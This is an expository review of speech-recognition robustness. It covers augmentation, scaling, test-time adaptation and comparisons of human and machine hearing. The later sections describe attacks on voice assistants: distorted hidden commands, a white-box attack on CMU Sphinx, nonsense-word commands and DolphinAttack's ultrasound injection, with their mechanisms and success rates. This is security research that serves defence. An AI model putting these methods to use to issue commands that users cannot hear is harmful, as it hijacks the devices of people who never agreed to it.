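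Children's pitch and formants differ from adults' by different factors, so *Transfer Learning for Robust Low-Resource Children's Speech ASR* (2022) proposes warping the source and the filter of adult speech separately. Recognisers can also be trained on cloned children's voices, but in the experiment by Goodarzi and colleagues these helped much less than real recordings did.

*Recent Progress in the CUHK Dysarthric Speech Recognition System* (2022) describes changing the speed of healthy speech to match the pace of a particular speaker with dysarthria. The speed factor is the healthy speaker's average phoneme length divided by the dysarthric speaker's. If these averages are 80 and 120 milliseconds, the software plays the healthy speech at 0.67 times its original speed. This imitates the dysarthric speaker's average pace but not their uneven timing.

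Research from 2026 still uses these methods for impaired speech. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) uses time stretching to imitate an unusual speaking rate and VTLP to imitate the resonances of a mouth altered by surgery. VTLP's simple warp can imitate a longer or shorter vocal tract, but surgery may change the tract's shape and move each formant differently. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) adds random phase disturbances meant to resemble the unsteady, effortful voice of some people with dysarthria.

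### The limits of the trained range

The altered copies in most of these experiments stay close to the originals. Playing speech at 1.1 times its speed raises its pitch by 1.7 semitones, while the mildest speed-up in Speech Robust Bench, 1.25 times, raises it by 3.9. Recognisers trained on such copies shouldn't fail abruptly above 1.1 times, because the speakers in the training data already differ from one another. But this training doesn't prepare them for speech at double speed, and the Morse code network of Jacques and colleagues failed when the speed differed even slightly from the one it was trained on.

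Ko, Park, Fucci and their colleagues all tested their recognisers on ordinary recordings. Their results show that augmentation can improve accuracy on ordinary speech, but give little indication of how much further a voice can change before the recogniser fails.

Widening the range can also reduce accuracy. A warp moves the formants but leaves the transcript unchanged, so strong warps can give two different vowels nearly the same formants. The network then has to rely more on context. In Fucci and colleagues' experiment, even warps of up to 10% raised the WER for both sexes, with 15% more errors for men on the second set of talks. The study of speech after oral cancer, however, describes VTLP as consistently helpful on typical speech. VTLP also helped in the experiments by Ko and colleagues, but their recogniser was older and had no SpecAugment. A network that already trains on heavily masked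 speech may have less to gain from further distortion.

Converting too many recordings also did harm. Fucci and colleagues got a WER of 10.9% on their development set when they converted 30% of the women's recordings and 70% of the men's to the other sex, and 11.9% when they converted every recording. Still, a network trained only on converted voices was just one percentage point worse on natural speech, so the software's artefacts did not make the training data unusable.

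### Hours of audio or size of model

Broader training data may make these alterations less necessary. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They call this weak supervision because nobody checked most of the transcripts by hand. They filtered out many poor transcripts, including those from other recognisers. They trained the original models without augmentation, but trained a later version, Whisper large-v2, with SpecAugment and for 2.5 times as many passes over the data.

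Radford and colleagues argue that a recogniser trained on one collection of recordings learns that collection's quirks and fails on others, even if it scores very well on the first. Whisper large-v2 and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other test sets, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. Whisper was about five times larger, so its training data, its size or both could explain the gap. But the smallest Whisper model did roughly as well on the other sets as the best model trained only on LibriSpeech.

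A cleaner experiment kept the size of the model fixed and varied the amount of audio.

| Hours of training audio | Average WER on English (%) |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 |

More data clearly helped, but the last twelvefold increase lowered the WER by only one percentage point.

Shah and colleagues reached a different conclusion with Speech Robust Bench. They plotted each model's rise in WER on altered speech against its number of weights and against its hours of training data. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy, while the amount of data seemed to have only a minor influence. They note that this somewhat contradicts the prevailing view, and cite Radford and colleagues as an example of that view.

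The evidence that model size helps is good within the Whisper family, where larger models trained on the same audio did much better. The evidence against an effect from the amount of training data is weaker. Of the 19 English models for which Shah and colleagues list both size and hours of training audio, nine are versions of Whisper, all with at least 563,000 hours. These nine provide strong evidence about the effect of size but almost none about the effect of hours, and the wide spread in their results makes any trend across hours harder to see. The list also treats audio without transcripts, which models such as HuBERT use in the first stage of training, as equivalent to Whisper's transcribed audio.

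Comparing models of similar size suggests that data does matter. The scores below are for the benchmark's special effects on LibriSpeech, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Hours listed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 960 | 15.8 |
| HuBERT large | 317 | 60,000, mostly untranscribed | 12.3 |
| HuBERT extra-large | 964 | 60,000, mostly untranscribed | 13.3 |
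| Whisper small | 244 | 680,000, transcribed | 4.5 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 680,000, transcribed | 14.8 |

Whisper small is far more tolerant than either HuBERT model despite being smaller, and tripling HuBERT's size brought no improvement. But Whisper also has a different decoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data either. Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper tolerates effects because of the variety of its training audio, which may have included music and film soundtracks.

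A correlation across so few models, many of them related, can't show that size matters more than data. A model most likely needs both varied audio and enough weights to learn tolerance from it. Radford and colleagues trained some models on smaller amounts of audio, and testing those on speech with altered pitch and speed would show how much the data contributes.

### Adapting to each recording

Some recent methods, known as test-time adaptation, change some of the network's weights after training, without a correct transcript to learn from. Lee and Rose's earlier system also adapted to single recordings, but it changed only the warp factor.

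One common method adjusts the recogniser to make it more certain of its output, in the hope that the same changes will also make it better suited to the voice and the room. It does this by minimising entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where the sum runs over the possible transcripts y. With only two possible transcripts, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

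This is harder in a decoder where each word depends on the previous ones. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the calculation has two parts. One makes the model more certain at each step of a transcript it has already produced, and the other makes it more likely to produce transcripts with little uncertainty. Earlier methods often used only one of these. Huang and colleagues used both to adapt Whisper to each recording, restoring the original weights before the next. Accuracy improved across more than 20 kinds of test speech, covering noise, accents and different languages.

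A model can become more certain without becoming more accurate, though. Reducing uncertainty could, for example, strengthen the loops in which Whisper repeats a phrase. *SLM-TTA* (2025), which adapts language models that take speech as input, shows that too much adaptation can undo some of the gain. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the WER fell from 5.83% to 5.23%, then rose to 5.49% as adaptation continued. With a threshold based on the model's confidence, the WER kept falling, to 4.99%.

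*Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) instead uses a method that rewards transcripts whose meaning fits the audio. On the smallest Whisper model, it was faster than SUTA, an established entropy-based method, though SUTA was slightly more accurate in one of eight kinds of noise. These gains on noise and accents may not carry over to large changes of pitch or tempo.

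Adaptation also makes every transcription require more computing resources. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), most adaptation methods for speech must calculate how each adjustable weight in the encoder affects the result, which takes so much memory that the methods are hard to use with large models.

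## Where human and machine listening part

Some altered speech is hard for both people and recognisers, so a recogniser's errors alone don't show that machine and human listening differ. Researchers have to test both on the same kinds of sound to find out, but many never test people. Katkov and colleagues concluded that recognisers perform well below humans on distorted speech, but they took the human side of the comparison from earlier research.

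### Listening at changed speeds

*Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* (Ghitza, 2014) reviews studies in which people understood moderately compressed speech perfectly but got more than half of the words wrong above about three times normal speed. In *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates*, Valentini-Botinhao, Wester and colleagues (2019) found that listeners understood normal speech sped up by software better than speech that was spoken fast. Shortening the silences twice as much as the speech improved understanding further.

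*AI-Guided Learning* (2026) compared the accuracy of people and a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 on speech at 0.25 to 2 times normal speed. Above normal speed, human and machine accuracy correlated at 0.99, which the study uses to justify replacing human listeners with a recogniser. But only four of the tested speeds are above normal, and any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly, even if one is much lower than the other. On slowed speech, people lost far less accuracy than the recogniser did.

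### Four recognisers in classic listening experiments

Since the 1950s, researchers have distorted speech in systematic ways to find out which parts of it people need. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) ran many of these experiments on four recognisers: DeepSpeech (a recurrent network), Silero (a convolutional one) and wav2vec 2.0, which all use CTC, and Fairseq S2T, an encoder-decoder model. All four were trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and got about 80% of the words right on unaltered test recordings.

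The researchers compared the shape of each recogniser's error curve with published human curves by eye, without testing new listeners. They also tried many settings of each alteration, including 58 window lengths for reversed speech and 40 levels of stretching or compression. They could therefore detect a human-like pattern even if it appeared at different settings than in people.

| Alteration | People | Recognisers |
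|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the samples within short windows | Understanding falls steeply as the windows get longer | Similar, with nothing recognisable from about 2 ms |
| Playing short windows backwards | Perfect at 5 to 50 ms, partly intelligible above 100 ms | Similar |
| Stretching or compressing, pitch unchanged | Errors rise in both directions, faster for compression | Similar |
| Averaging the sound into blocks, like a pixelated picture | Easier than backwards windows of the same length | Similar |
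| Replacing some windows with noise or silence | Good with windows of 10 to 100 ms | Models differ, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
| Compressing, then inserting silences | Understanding recovers | All four get worse |

When speech was stretched or compressed, the recognisers' errors followed the same U-shaped curve as people's. Errors were lowest at normal speed and highest at a quarter of normal speed and at four times normal speed.

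Adolfi and colleagues warn against reading too much into such similarities. Much of the information in speech lies at particular timescales, so damage at those timescales should impair any system that relies on that information, however it works. Systems with similar curves can also make different numbers of errors.

### Gaps that help people

Silences normally make speech harder to follow. In *Temporally segmented speech*, Huggins (1975) inserted 200-millisecond silences into continuous speech. Intelligibility fell from about 90% to about 10% as he shortened the pieces of speech between the silences from 200 to 30 milliseconds.

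Adding silences can make compressed speech easier to understand. Ghitza and Greenberg (2009), in *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception*, compressed 96 synthetic sentences to a third of their length, and listeners got fewer than half of the words right. The researchers then cut the compressed speech into 40-millisecond fragments and put a silence after each one. Errors fell as the silences grew to 80 milliseconds, then rose again with longer silences. Each 40-millisecond fragment contains 120 milliseconds of the original speech, so an 80-millisecond silence restores the original pace.

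Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023) also found this recovery in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*. Their compressed sentences ran at 15.6 syllables a second, and inserting 100 milliseconds of silence between syllables lowered the rate to 6.1.

None of the four recognisers recovered as Adolfi and colleagues lengthened the silences. The systems' errors kept rising, even when the silences restored the speech to its original duration. The published graph shows speech at double speed, which people understand without help, but the researchers found no recovery at other compression rates or window lengths either. Their longest silences were twice as long as the speech beside them, just enough to restore the original pace of speech played at triple speed.

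### Landmarks, rhythms or unfamiliar sounds

One explanation for the human recovery is that listeners rely on acoustic landmarks, such as the sudden rise in loudness at the start of a syllable. Compression crowds the landmarks together, and silences space them out again.

Another possible explanation is that the brain processes speech in time with its own rhythms. The theta rhythm, which has an upper limit of about nine cycles a second, would divide speech into pieces of roughly a syllable. It couldn't track syllables that arrive faster than that, but inserting silences would lower the syllable rate to within its range.

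Ghitza tested for such a limit with eight listeners, who heard seven-digit numbers at up to eight times normal speed and typed the last four digits. At every speed, they could follow up to about nine fragments a second, each containing roughly one syllable. At eight times normal speed, a 200-millisecond syllable would last 25 milliseconds, and adding 86 milliseconds of silence would bring the rate down to nine syllables a second. The speech would still run at about 1.8 times its original pace, so listeners don't need the original timing restored.

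Ghitza and Greenberg also found that silences of unequal length averaging 80 milliseconds raised the error rate. Both explanations can account for this, because unequal silences disturb the spacing of the landmarks as well as the rhythm. The rhythm explanation also hasn't been fully tested on a computer. According to *Neuro-oscillatory models of cortical speech processing* (2025), nobody had implemented its best-known version, TEMPO, and run it on real speech.

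Adolfi and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people process speech at two timescales at once, about 25 to 50 and 150 to 250 milliseconds. When compression damages the fine detail, listeners could still rely on the coarser pattern.

All three accounts involve mechanisms that the tested recognisers lack. Adolfi and colleagues therefore argue that more training or larger models wouldn't solve the problem, but their experiment can't establish this. All four models learned from the same collection of audiobooks, which rarely contain words broken up by silences every tenth of a second. People haven't practised on such speech either, but they have spent their lives listening to speech through noises like slamming doors and passing traffic. Whisper, which came out later, learned from far more varied audio. Testing it on compressed speech with silences would show how much training matters,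 but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Speech reduced to noise or tones

Noise vocoding splits speech into frequency bands and replaces the sound in each band with noise that follows only the slow changes in the original's loudness. Researchers use it to imitate what people hear through a cochlear implant. It removes the pitch and, when there are few bands, badly blurs the formants.

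Sinha and Azadpour (2023), in *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations*, tested Whisper on this kind of speech. In quiet, it scored about 25% on sentences with four bands and over 90% with six. On single words it scored 10% with four bands and 60% with six, so context helped it greatly. Adding bands improved Whisper's scores much as it had improved people's in earlier studies.

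Whisper did slightly worse than people when the speech had few frequency bands or loud noise. But the people knew they were about to hear distorted speech, could get used to it during the session and, in one study, received feedback.

Adaptation matters even more for sine-wave speech, which replaces a voice with a few pure tones, usually three that follow the formants. In *Demos*, Rubin, Remez and Pardo use it to argue that no single acoustic element is essential for perceiving speech. People who have never heard sine-wave speech often don't recognise it as speech, but *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* describes how a short period of training can make the same sounds much easier to understand. A recogniser without test-time adaptation can't improve this way.

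### Recognisers that hear better than people

In ordinary noise, the best recognisers can now match or beat people. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, played sentences to native British listeners and to versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They used steady noise or pub noise, and some speakers wore a cotton face mask. The sentences had no context, and their words were hard to predict from one another. Whisper large-v3 did as well as the listeners in pub noise and better in every other condition, while the other systems did worse than the listeners.

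The errors also differed. Listeners often wrote down only part of a sentence, while Whisper tended to fill the gaps with wrong words. Whisper large-v3 was trained on more than 500 years of speech, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study.

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* found a similar difference with noisy Arabic speech. Sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19% of words and inserted 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and inserted 19%.

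People still outperform speech recognisers on some kinds of damaged audio. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people did better than Whisper and Google's recogniser on audio damaged in bursts, and their lead grew with the length of the bursts. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that people caught 80% of key words in noise as loud as the speech, while a recogniser had an error rate above 80% in heavy noise. When two people spoke at once, the recogniser often mixed up their words. A recogniser given two voices and no instructions has no basis for choosing which one to transcribe. The study had only nine listeners and took some of its human figures from earlier research.

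### Noise that a network treats as a word

Metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for neural networks. They gave a network a recording of a word and stored its activations (the numbers it computes) at one stage. They then gradually altered white noise until it produced nearly the same activations. Each stage of these networks receives only the previous stage's output, so the later stages matched too, and the network identified the same word.

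If people ignored the same differences between sounds as the network does, they would also recognise the word. Feather and colleagues tested this with two convolutional networks that identify spoken words and begin with a simulation of the inner ear. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and chose the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. They could recognise words in metamers matched at early stages of the networks, but their accuracy dropped sharply for metamers matched at late stages, which sounded like noise.

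The metamers that people found hard to recognise were mostly ones that other networks also failed on, so much of the mismatch comes from quirks of the individual network. Other audio networks recognised a standard audio network's metamers somewhat better than other image networks recognised those of a comparable image network, perhaps because all the audio networks shared the simulated ear.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural speech. This training repeatedly finds small changes that fool the network and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. It helped most when the researchers applied the changes to the output of the simulated ear. Random changes of the same size didn't have the same benefit. Among the adversarially trained audio networks, those that resisted attacks better didn't produce metamers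 that were clearly easier to recognise.

Resembling the brain in other ways doesn't guarantee that a network hears as people do, either. *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026) found similarities between the layers of speech recognisers and brain responses to speech in noise, and concluded that recognisers develop human-like processing. But Feather and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how well an audio network predicted activity in the auditory cortex and how recognisable its metamers were. Their networks only had to identify one word per clip, so a full recogniser with a decoder that models language may behave differently.

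### Excess sensitivity and excess invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways a network and a person can disagree. For speech, let x be a recording, x′ an altered version, D the recogniser's transcript and o what a person hears.

- Excess sensitivity: D(x′) ≠ D(x), although o(x′) = o(x). The recogniser reacts to a difference that people ignore.
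- Excess invariance: D(x′) = D(x), although o(x′) ≠ o(x). The recogniser ignores a difference that people rely on.

Jacobsen and colleagues could replace the visible content of almost any image without changing any of the 1,000 scores that determined an image classifier's answer. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for the right answer but not for using all the evidence. A network may then need only a few highly predictive features to answer correctly.

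Reliance on too few cues could explain both a recogniser's ordinary errors and its vulnerability to attacks. Suppose a recogniser identifies a vowel mainly by energy in two narrow frequency bands. A pitch shift that moves this energy will cause an error, even though people still recognise the vowel from its surroundings. The recogniser will also mistake noise for the vowel if the noise has the right energy in those two bands, while people will hear only noise.

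Here is how the scheme applies to three altered sounds, the last of which appears twice.

| Altered sound | Compared with | People hear | Recogniser writes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-shifted sentence | The original sentence | The same words | Different words | Excess sensitivity |
| Hidden voice command | The same command spoken clearly | Noise | The same words | Excess invariance |
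| Sentence with a faint added sound | The original sentence | The same words | Different words | Excess sensitivity |
| Sentence with a faint added sound | A clear reading of the attacker's text | Different words | The same words | Excess invariance |

The pitch-shifted sentence fits the definition of excess sensitivity whether the error comes from moved formants, unfamiliar pitch or software artefacts, so the label doesn't identify the cause. After an extreme shift, people may misunderstand the sentence too, in which case it no longer fits.

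Hidden commands fit the scheme best, because they work like metamers and need only produce the same transcript, not the same activations. But some of the invariance behind them, such as the loss of phase, comes from the processing before the neural network, so training the network can't remove it. People still understand speech when each 50-millisecond piece is played backwards, which changes the phases but keeps the magnitudes in each piece, so discarding phase doesn't always separate machines from people.

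The faint added sound belongs in both categories, depending on the comparison, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out for images. People may hardly notice such a sound. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), a study of attacks on noise-removal software, 15 audio and multimedia researchers did little better than chance at telling attacked clips from the originals. But these categories don't explain why a deliberately chosen sound can do so much more harm than random noise of the same strength. In experiments by Feather and colleagues, training on random changes gave much less protection against attacks than adversarial training did, so handling everyday noise well doesn't make a network safe from attack.

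Reducing one mismatch can also make the other worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that image networks trained to resist small changes were more likely to miss small changes that altered what a picture showed. Feather and colleagues found that similar training made metamers more recognisable, but they started from noise, while Jacobsen searched near natural images. Training a speech recogniser on strong formant warps may carry a similar risk.

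The scheme is of little use for a command in a cloned voice, because people and the recogniser identify the same words. It also treats human hearing as a fixed standard, but a listener who has learned to understand sine-wave speech hears words where others hear whistles.

The scheme also doesn't account for recognisers that recognise speech better than people do. Whisper large-v3 may correctly transcribe an ordinary spoken command played under loud, steady noise when people in the room can't make it out. By the definitions, the recogniser is too invariant because it ignores noise that stops people from understanding the words, even though its transcript is right.

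## Commands that machines recognise and people cannot

Hidden voice commands exploit excess invariance, in which the recogniser ignores details of a sound that people need to understand speech. An attacker changes those details so that people hear noise but the recogniser still detects words.

### Different sounds with the same features

Reversing a very short sound shows how this can happen. The table gives the Fourier transform of four samples, played forwards and backwards.

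| Samples | Fourier transform | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i | 10, 2.83, 2, 2.83 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 2 − 2i, 2, 2 + 2i | 10, 2.83, 2, 2.83 |

A recogniser that keeps only the magnitudes receives the same four numbers for the rising wave and the falling wave. Two different waves can also have the same magnitudes over a full frame of 400 samples.

An attacker reverses many short pieces of a command but keeps the pieces in order. Reversing the whole command would not work, because the frames would arrive in the wrong order. Even with short pieces, the recogniser's frames match the original ones only approximately, because they overlap and the attacker rarely knows where they start. Reversing short pieces roughly preserves the broad shape of the spectrum, including the formants, but disturbs the harmonics. The command is often still recognised, because recognisers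 depend much more on formants than on pitch.

Another method reduces a spoken command to its MFCCs, the compact features that older recognisers use, then builds a new sound from those features, with noise in place of the detail they leave out. The new sound has nearly the same features as the command but may be hard for a person to understand.

### The first hidden commands

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gave the first demonstration, using the second method. The title comes from a phrase that Google Now, Google's voice assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers distorted five commands, including ones to open a website, make a call and send a text message. They played the results to a phone from loudspeakers about 30 centimetres away in a quiet room, and every sound they had selected worked.

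More than 95% of listeners recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. Guesses for the distorted version included "cookie coo coo", "People hall" and "Open Google". Longer commands were easier to understand, probably because of their context, and more people recognised the name Facebook than the name of the webcomic xkcd.

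Vaidya and colleagues scored each guess by dividing the number of wrong phonemes by the number in the command. The median score for the distorted "OK Google" was 1, which they call a complete misinterpretation. But they state that the phrase has two phonemes, when it has eight. If they divided by two, the typical guess was much closer to the phrase than they thought, although most of the published guesses sound nothing like it. They had also picked the sounds partly because earlier listeners found them hard to understand. An attacker would do the same, but this selection means the results don't describe a typical distorted command.

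In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tested the same black-box method under harder conditions. They put an Android phone and an iPhone, both using Google's recogniser, about three metres from the loudspeakers that played the commands. Other loudspeakers played noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall, 15 decibels quieter than the commands. Each figure for the phones comes from 40 trials.

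| Command | Phones, normal (%) | Phones, distorted (%) | People, normal (%) | People, distorted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |

After distortion, the phones recognised "OK Google" as reliably as before, but most people no longer understood it. The attack failed on "call 911", which became harder for the phones to recognise but no harder for people to understand. Overall, the phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and people understood 41%.

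Carlini and colleagues blame their choice of sound for the failure. They knew what the recording said, and knowing the words makes them easier to hear, so they could not easily judge what a stranger would hear. They had believed this version of "call 911" was unintelligible. The phrase is also very familiar to Americans, and all the listeners were US citizens.

No listener heard both versions of the same command. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the same meaning as the command, without knowing which version the listener had heard. Judging by meaning makes it harder to show that people cannot understand the commands, because even "activate airplane functionality" would count as understood. The listeners could also replay the sounds and earned a bonus for correct answers, whereas a phone's owner would hear the command once, without expecting it.

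### Working backwards from the model

Carlini and colleagues also carried out a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of the older type that represents speech sounds with mixtures of bell curves. They first used their knowledge of the model only to reproduce the features of a spoken command more exactly, but the results were no better than those of the black-box method.

The researchers made progress when they stopped imitating a spoken command. They started from the text, worked out which internal states Sphinx would have to pass through to output it, and used a program to search for a sound that would produce those states. Because many different sets of features can lead to the same states, the search had much more freedom to move away from normal speech. The attack therefore exploits differences in features that don't change the model's states, as well as the information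 that feature extraction discards.

The program also made each speech sound as short as Sphinx would accept, often about a third of its normal length. The length of a sound makes little difference to Sphinx, but people find speech at three times its normal speed hard to follow even without any other distortion.

Sphinx recognised more than 90% of the generated phrases when given them as audio files, but none when the researchers first tried playing them through a loudspeaker. To correct for the effects of the equipment, they had to play and record the sound repeatedly while the program adjusted it, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then recognised that command in 82 of 100 attempts, with the microphone half a metre away and almost no background noise. All 100 attempts used the same recording and loudspeaker, so the result doesn't show how often the method would work for other commands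 or in other rooms.

People understood almost none of the hidden commands. The judges accepted 74% of the transcriptions of normal speech but only one of the 377 transcriptions of hidden commands, three-quarters of which contained none of the right words. In another test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most apparently didn't recognise it as speech.

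Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, suspected that transcription was too hard a test, because people may understand part of a sound without being able to write it down. They made new sounds with the same white-box method and confirmed that people could hardly transcribe them. Listeners got 0.6% right after one hearing, and a group that could replay the sounds got none right. They then gave other listeners easier tasks with two possible answers, so that guessing would be right half the time.

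| Task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Tell a hidden phrase from the same sound played backwards | 70.6 |
| Decide whether a single sound contains speech | 62.2 |
| Choose the next word of a well-known phrase | 67.6 |
| Solve a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6 |

The first two tasks don't require understanding any words, since natural sounds tend to start abruptly and fade slowly, and reversal changes this. The last two tasks do require it, as listeners might have to choose whether "milk" or "medicine" completes the phrase "It is no use crying over spilled". Performance stayed about the same (69.8%) when Lepori and Firestone counted only trials in which people had heard the phrase once, before seeing the choices.

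Lepori and Firestone conclude from the sums that people can understand complete hidden messages, but 64.6% is not far above chance. If listeners either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew it for about 29% of the sums. They also knew in advance that each sound contained a sum with two numbers from zero to nine. Someone at home wouldn't be told what to listen for, though they might well expect a strange noise near a voice assistant to contain a command.

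White-box commands are therefore harder to understand than black-box ones, but people do not hear them as pure noise. The difference between human and machine hearing is smaller than the transcription test suggested.

### Four distortions and twelve systems

The white-box attack was slow and worked on one recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues looked for distortions that would work on almost any system, because most systems extract similar features. They used four, alone or in combination:

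- reversing short pieces of the recording
- giving each frequency a random phase while keeping its magnitude
- adding tones above the range of speech, which recognisers filter out but which can distract people from the words or drown them out
- time scaling, which makes the command faster

They tried these on ten speech recognisers and two services that identify speakers. Seven of the twelve were commercial products. They found at least one distorted version that worked for every phrase they tested on each system, and they report this as a success rate of 100%, though not every distorted version worked. A program can make a new version in a fraction of a second, so an attacker can try many and keep the best. For the commercial systems, the researchers usually needed fewer than ten attempts.

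The speaker identification services also matched the distorted recordings to the original speaker. The distortions preserve the features of both the voice and the words, so voice matching may not stop a hidden command made from a recording of the owner.

Abdullah and colleagues then played the most distorted working versions to a microphone about 30 centimetres away. Five commercial recognisers transcribed 16 of 20 correctly. Kaldi-DNN, an open-source recogniser, at first transcribed none, so the researchers used milder distortions. They think its training data contained too little noisy speech. If so, Kaldi-DNN resisted the attack because it handled distorted speech poorly. A recogniser that handles such speech better will also transcribe more hidden commands, so the weakness behind this attack is in one way the opposite of the one that causes errors on pitch-shifted voices.

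The attack also worked on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a recogniser that learns its own features. Abdullah and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack doesn't depend on conventional processing. But they also describe DeepSpeech's input as a spectrogram, which normally contains only magnitudes. If this one does too, DeepSpeech loses phase information just as conventional recognisers do, and the attack exploits that loss.

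### Why a faster command is harder to notice

A faster command leaves a listener less time to pick out words from a distorted sound, and it may be over before they start paying attention. People use the redundancy in speech to fill in what they miss, but speeding it up packs the remaining cues closer together, which leaves less time to work out one from another. The recogniser stores every frame and can process them all, as long as the sounds still resemble its training data.

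People understand moderately compressed speech well, so speeding up a command may not be enough to hide it, as Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore looked for the fastest version that each system still transcribed correctly and combined it with other distortions. Systems could tolerate less extra speed when the other distortions were strong. Only the Kaldi-DNN test over the air combined speed with reversal.

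It is also unclear whether they changed the pitch. They describe removing samples while keeping the sampling rate, which normally raises the pitch and formants, but say that the spectrum stays the same.

Abdullah and colleagues didn't test whether people could understand their sounds. They chose the final versions partly by listening to them, although they already knew the words. They argue that a small listening test would be redundant and prone to error, because research on hearing already shows that abrupt, irregular sounds are hard to interpret. They also criticise Carlini and colleagues for using Mechanical Turk, which gave no control over the listeners' age, first language, hearing or equipment.

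These are good reasons to run a better listening test, but they don't justify omitting one. General findings about irregular sounds can't show how many people would understand a particular command. Some findings even suggest that people might understand these commands, since people understand speech perfectly when each piece of 5 to 50 milliseconds is played backwards. But many of the reversed pieces in the attack were shorter than 5 milliseconds, so those experiments don't settle the question either.

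### Nonsense words

A command can also be hidden in sounds that people hear clearly but find meaningless. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, replaced the first consonants of words in a command to make rhyming nonsense words. Google Assistant transcribed "hurn glight squoo", for example, as "turn the lights blue".

The assistant seems to have no way of labelling a sound as a meaningless word, so it picks real words that fit. This attack relies on that behaviour rather than on lost phase or missing detail. The assistant transcribed three utterances of "voo terg spron" as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". Its language model can also make the attack easier, because once the assistant has taken the first nonsense word for "turn", "the lights" becomes a likely continuation.

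Successes were rare, however. Bispham and colleagues needed about 2,000 tests to find 15 nonsense versions of the commands that worked as audio files. They combined each of these with 15 nonsense versions of "Hey Google" and played all 225 combinations over the air. Four worked, but not reliably when replayed.

Seventeen people listened to 12 of the successful sounds, and eight of the listeners found no meaning in any of them. Three correctly wrote "turn on light" for one of the sounds. The paper reports this result but later says that none of the listeners heard a command.

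Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, used a search program to find false wake phrases for four assistants. The best three for each assistant woke it in 70% to 100% of attempts, but they sounded so much like the real phrases that people might also have mistaken them. Amazon's Echo was the most vulnerable, probably because "Alexa" is a single short word and short wake phrases are easier to imitate.

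Recognisers can also output words that nobody spoke when there is no attacker. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still writes sentences when a recording contains no speech. These errors are very different from a targeted attack because nobody chooses the text.

### Commands above the range of hearing

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) made commands that people can't hear by moving the speech to frequencies above 20,000 Hz. Phones filter out such frequencies, and Vaidya and colleagues had assumed that this generally ruled out inaudible commands.

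But the microphone can turn part of the ultrasound back into audible frequencies before the filter removes it. An ideal microphone would produce an electrical signal exactly proportional to the sound. A real one adds a small component proportional to the square of the sound:

output = A × input + B × input²

Squaring creates new frequencies. If the input contains tones at 25,000 and 25,400 Hz, the squared part contains their product, and

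2 cos a cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

The output therefore includes a tone at the difference between the two frequencies, 400 Hz, and another at their sum. The filter removes the original tones and the one at their sum, but lets the 400 Hz tone through because it is in the audible range. The microphone can recover the many frequencies in a spoken command in the same way.

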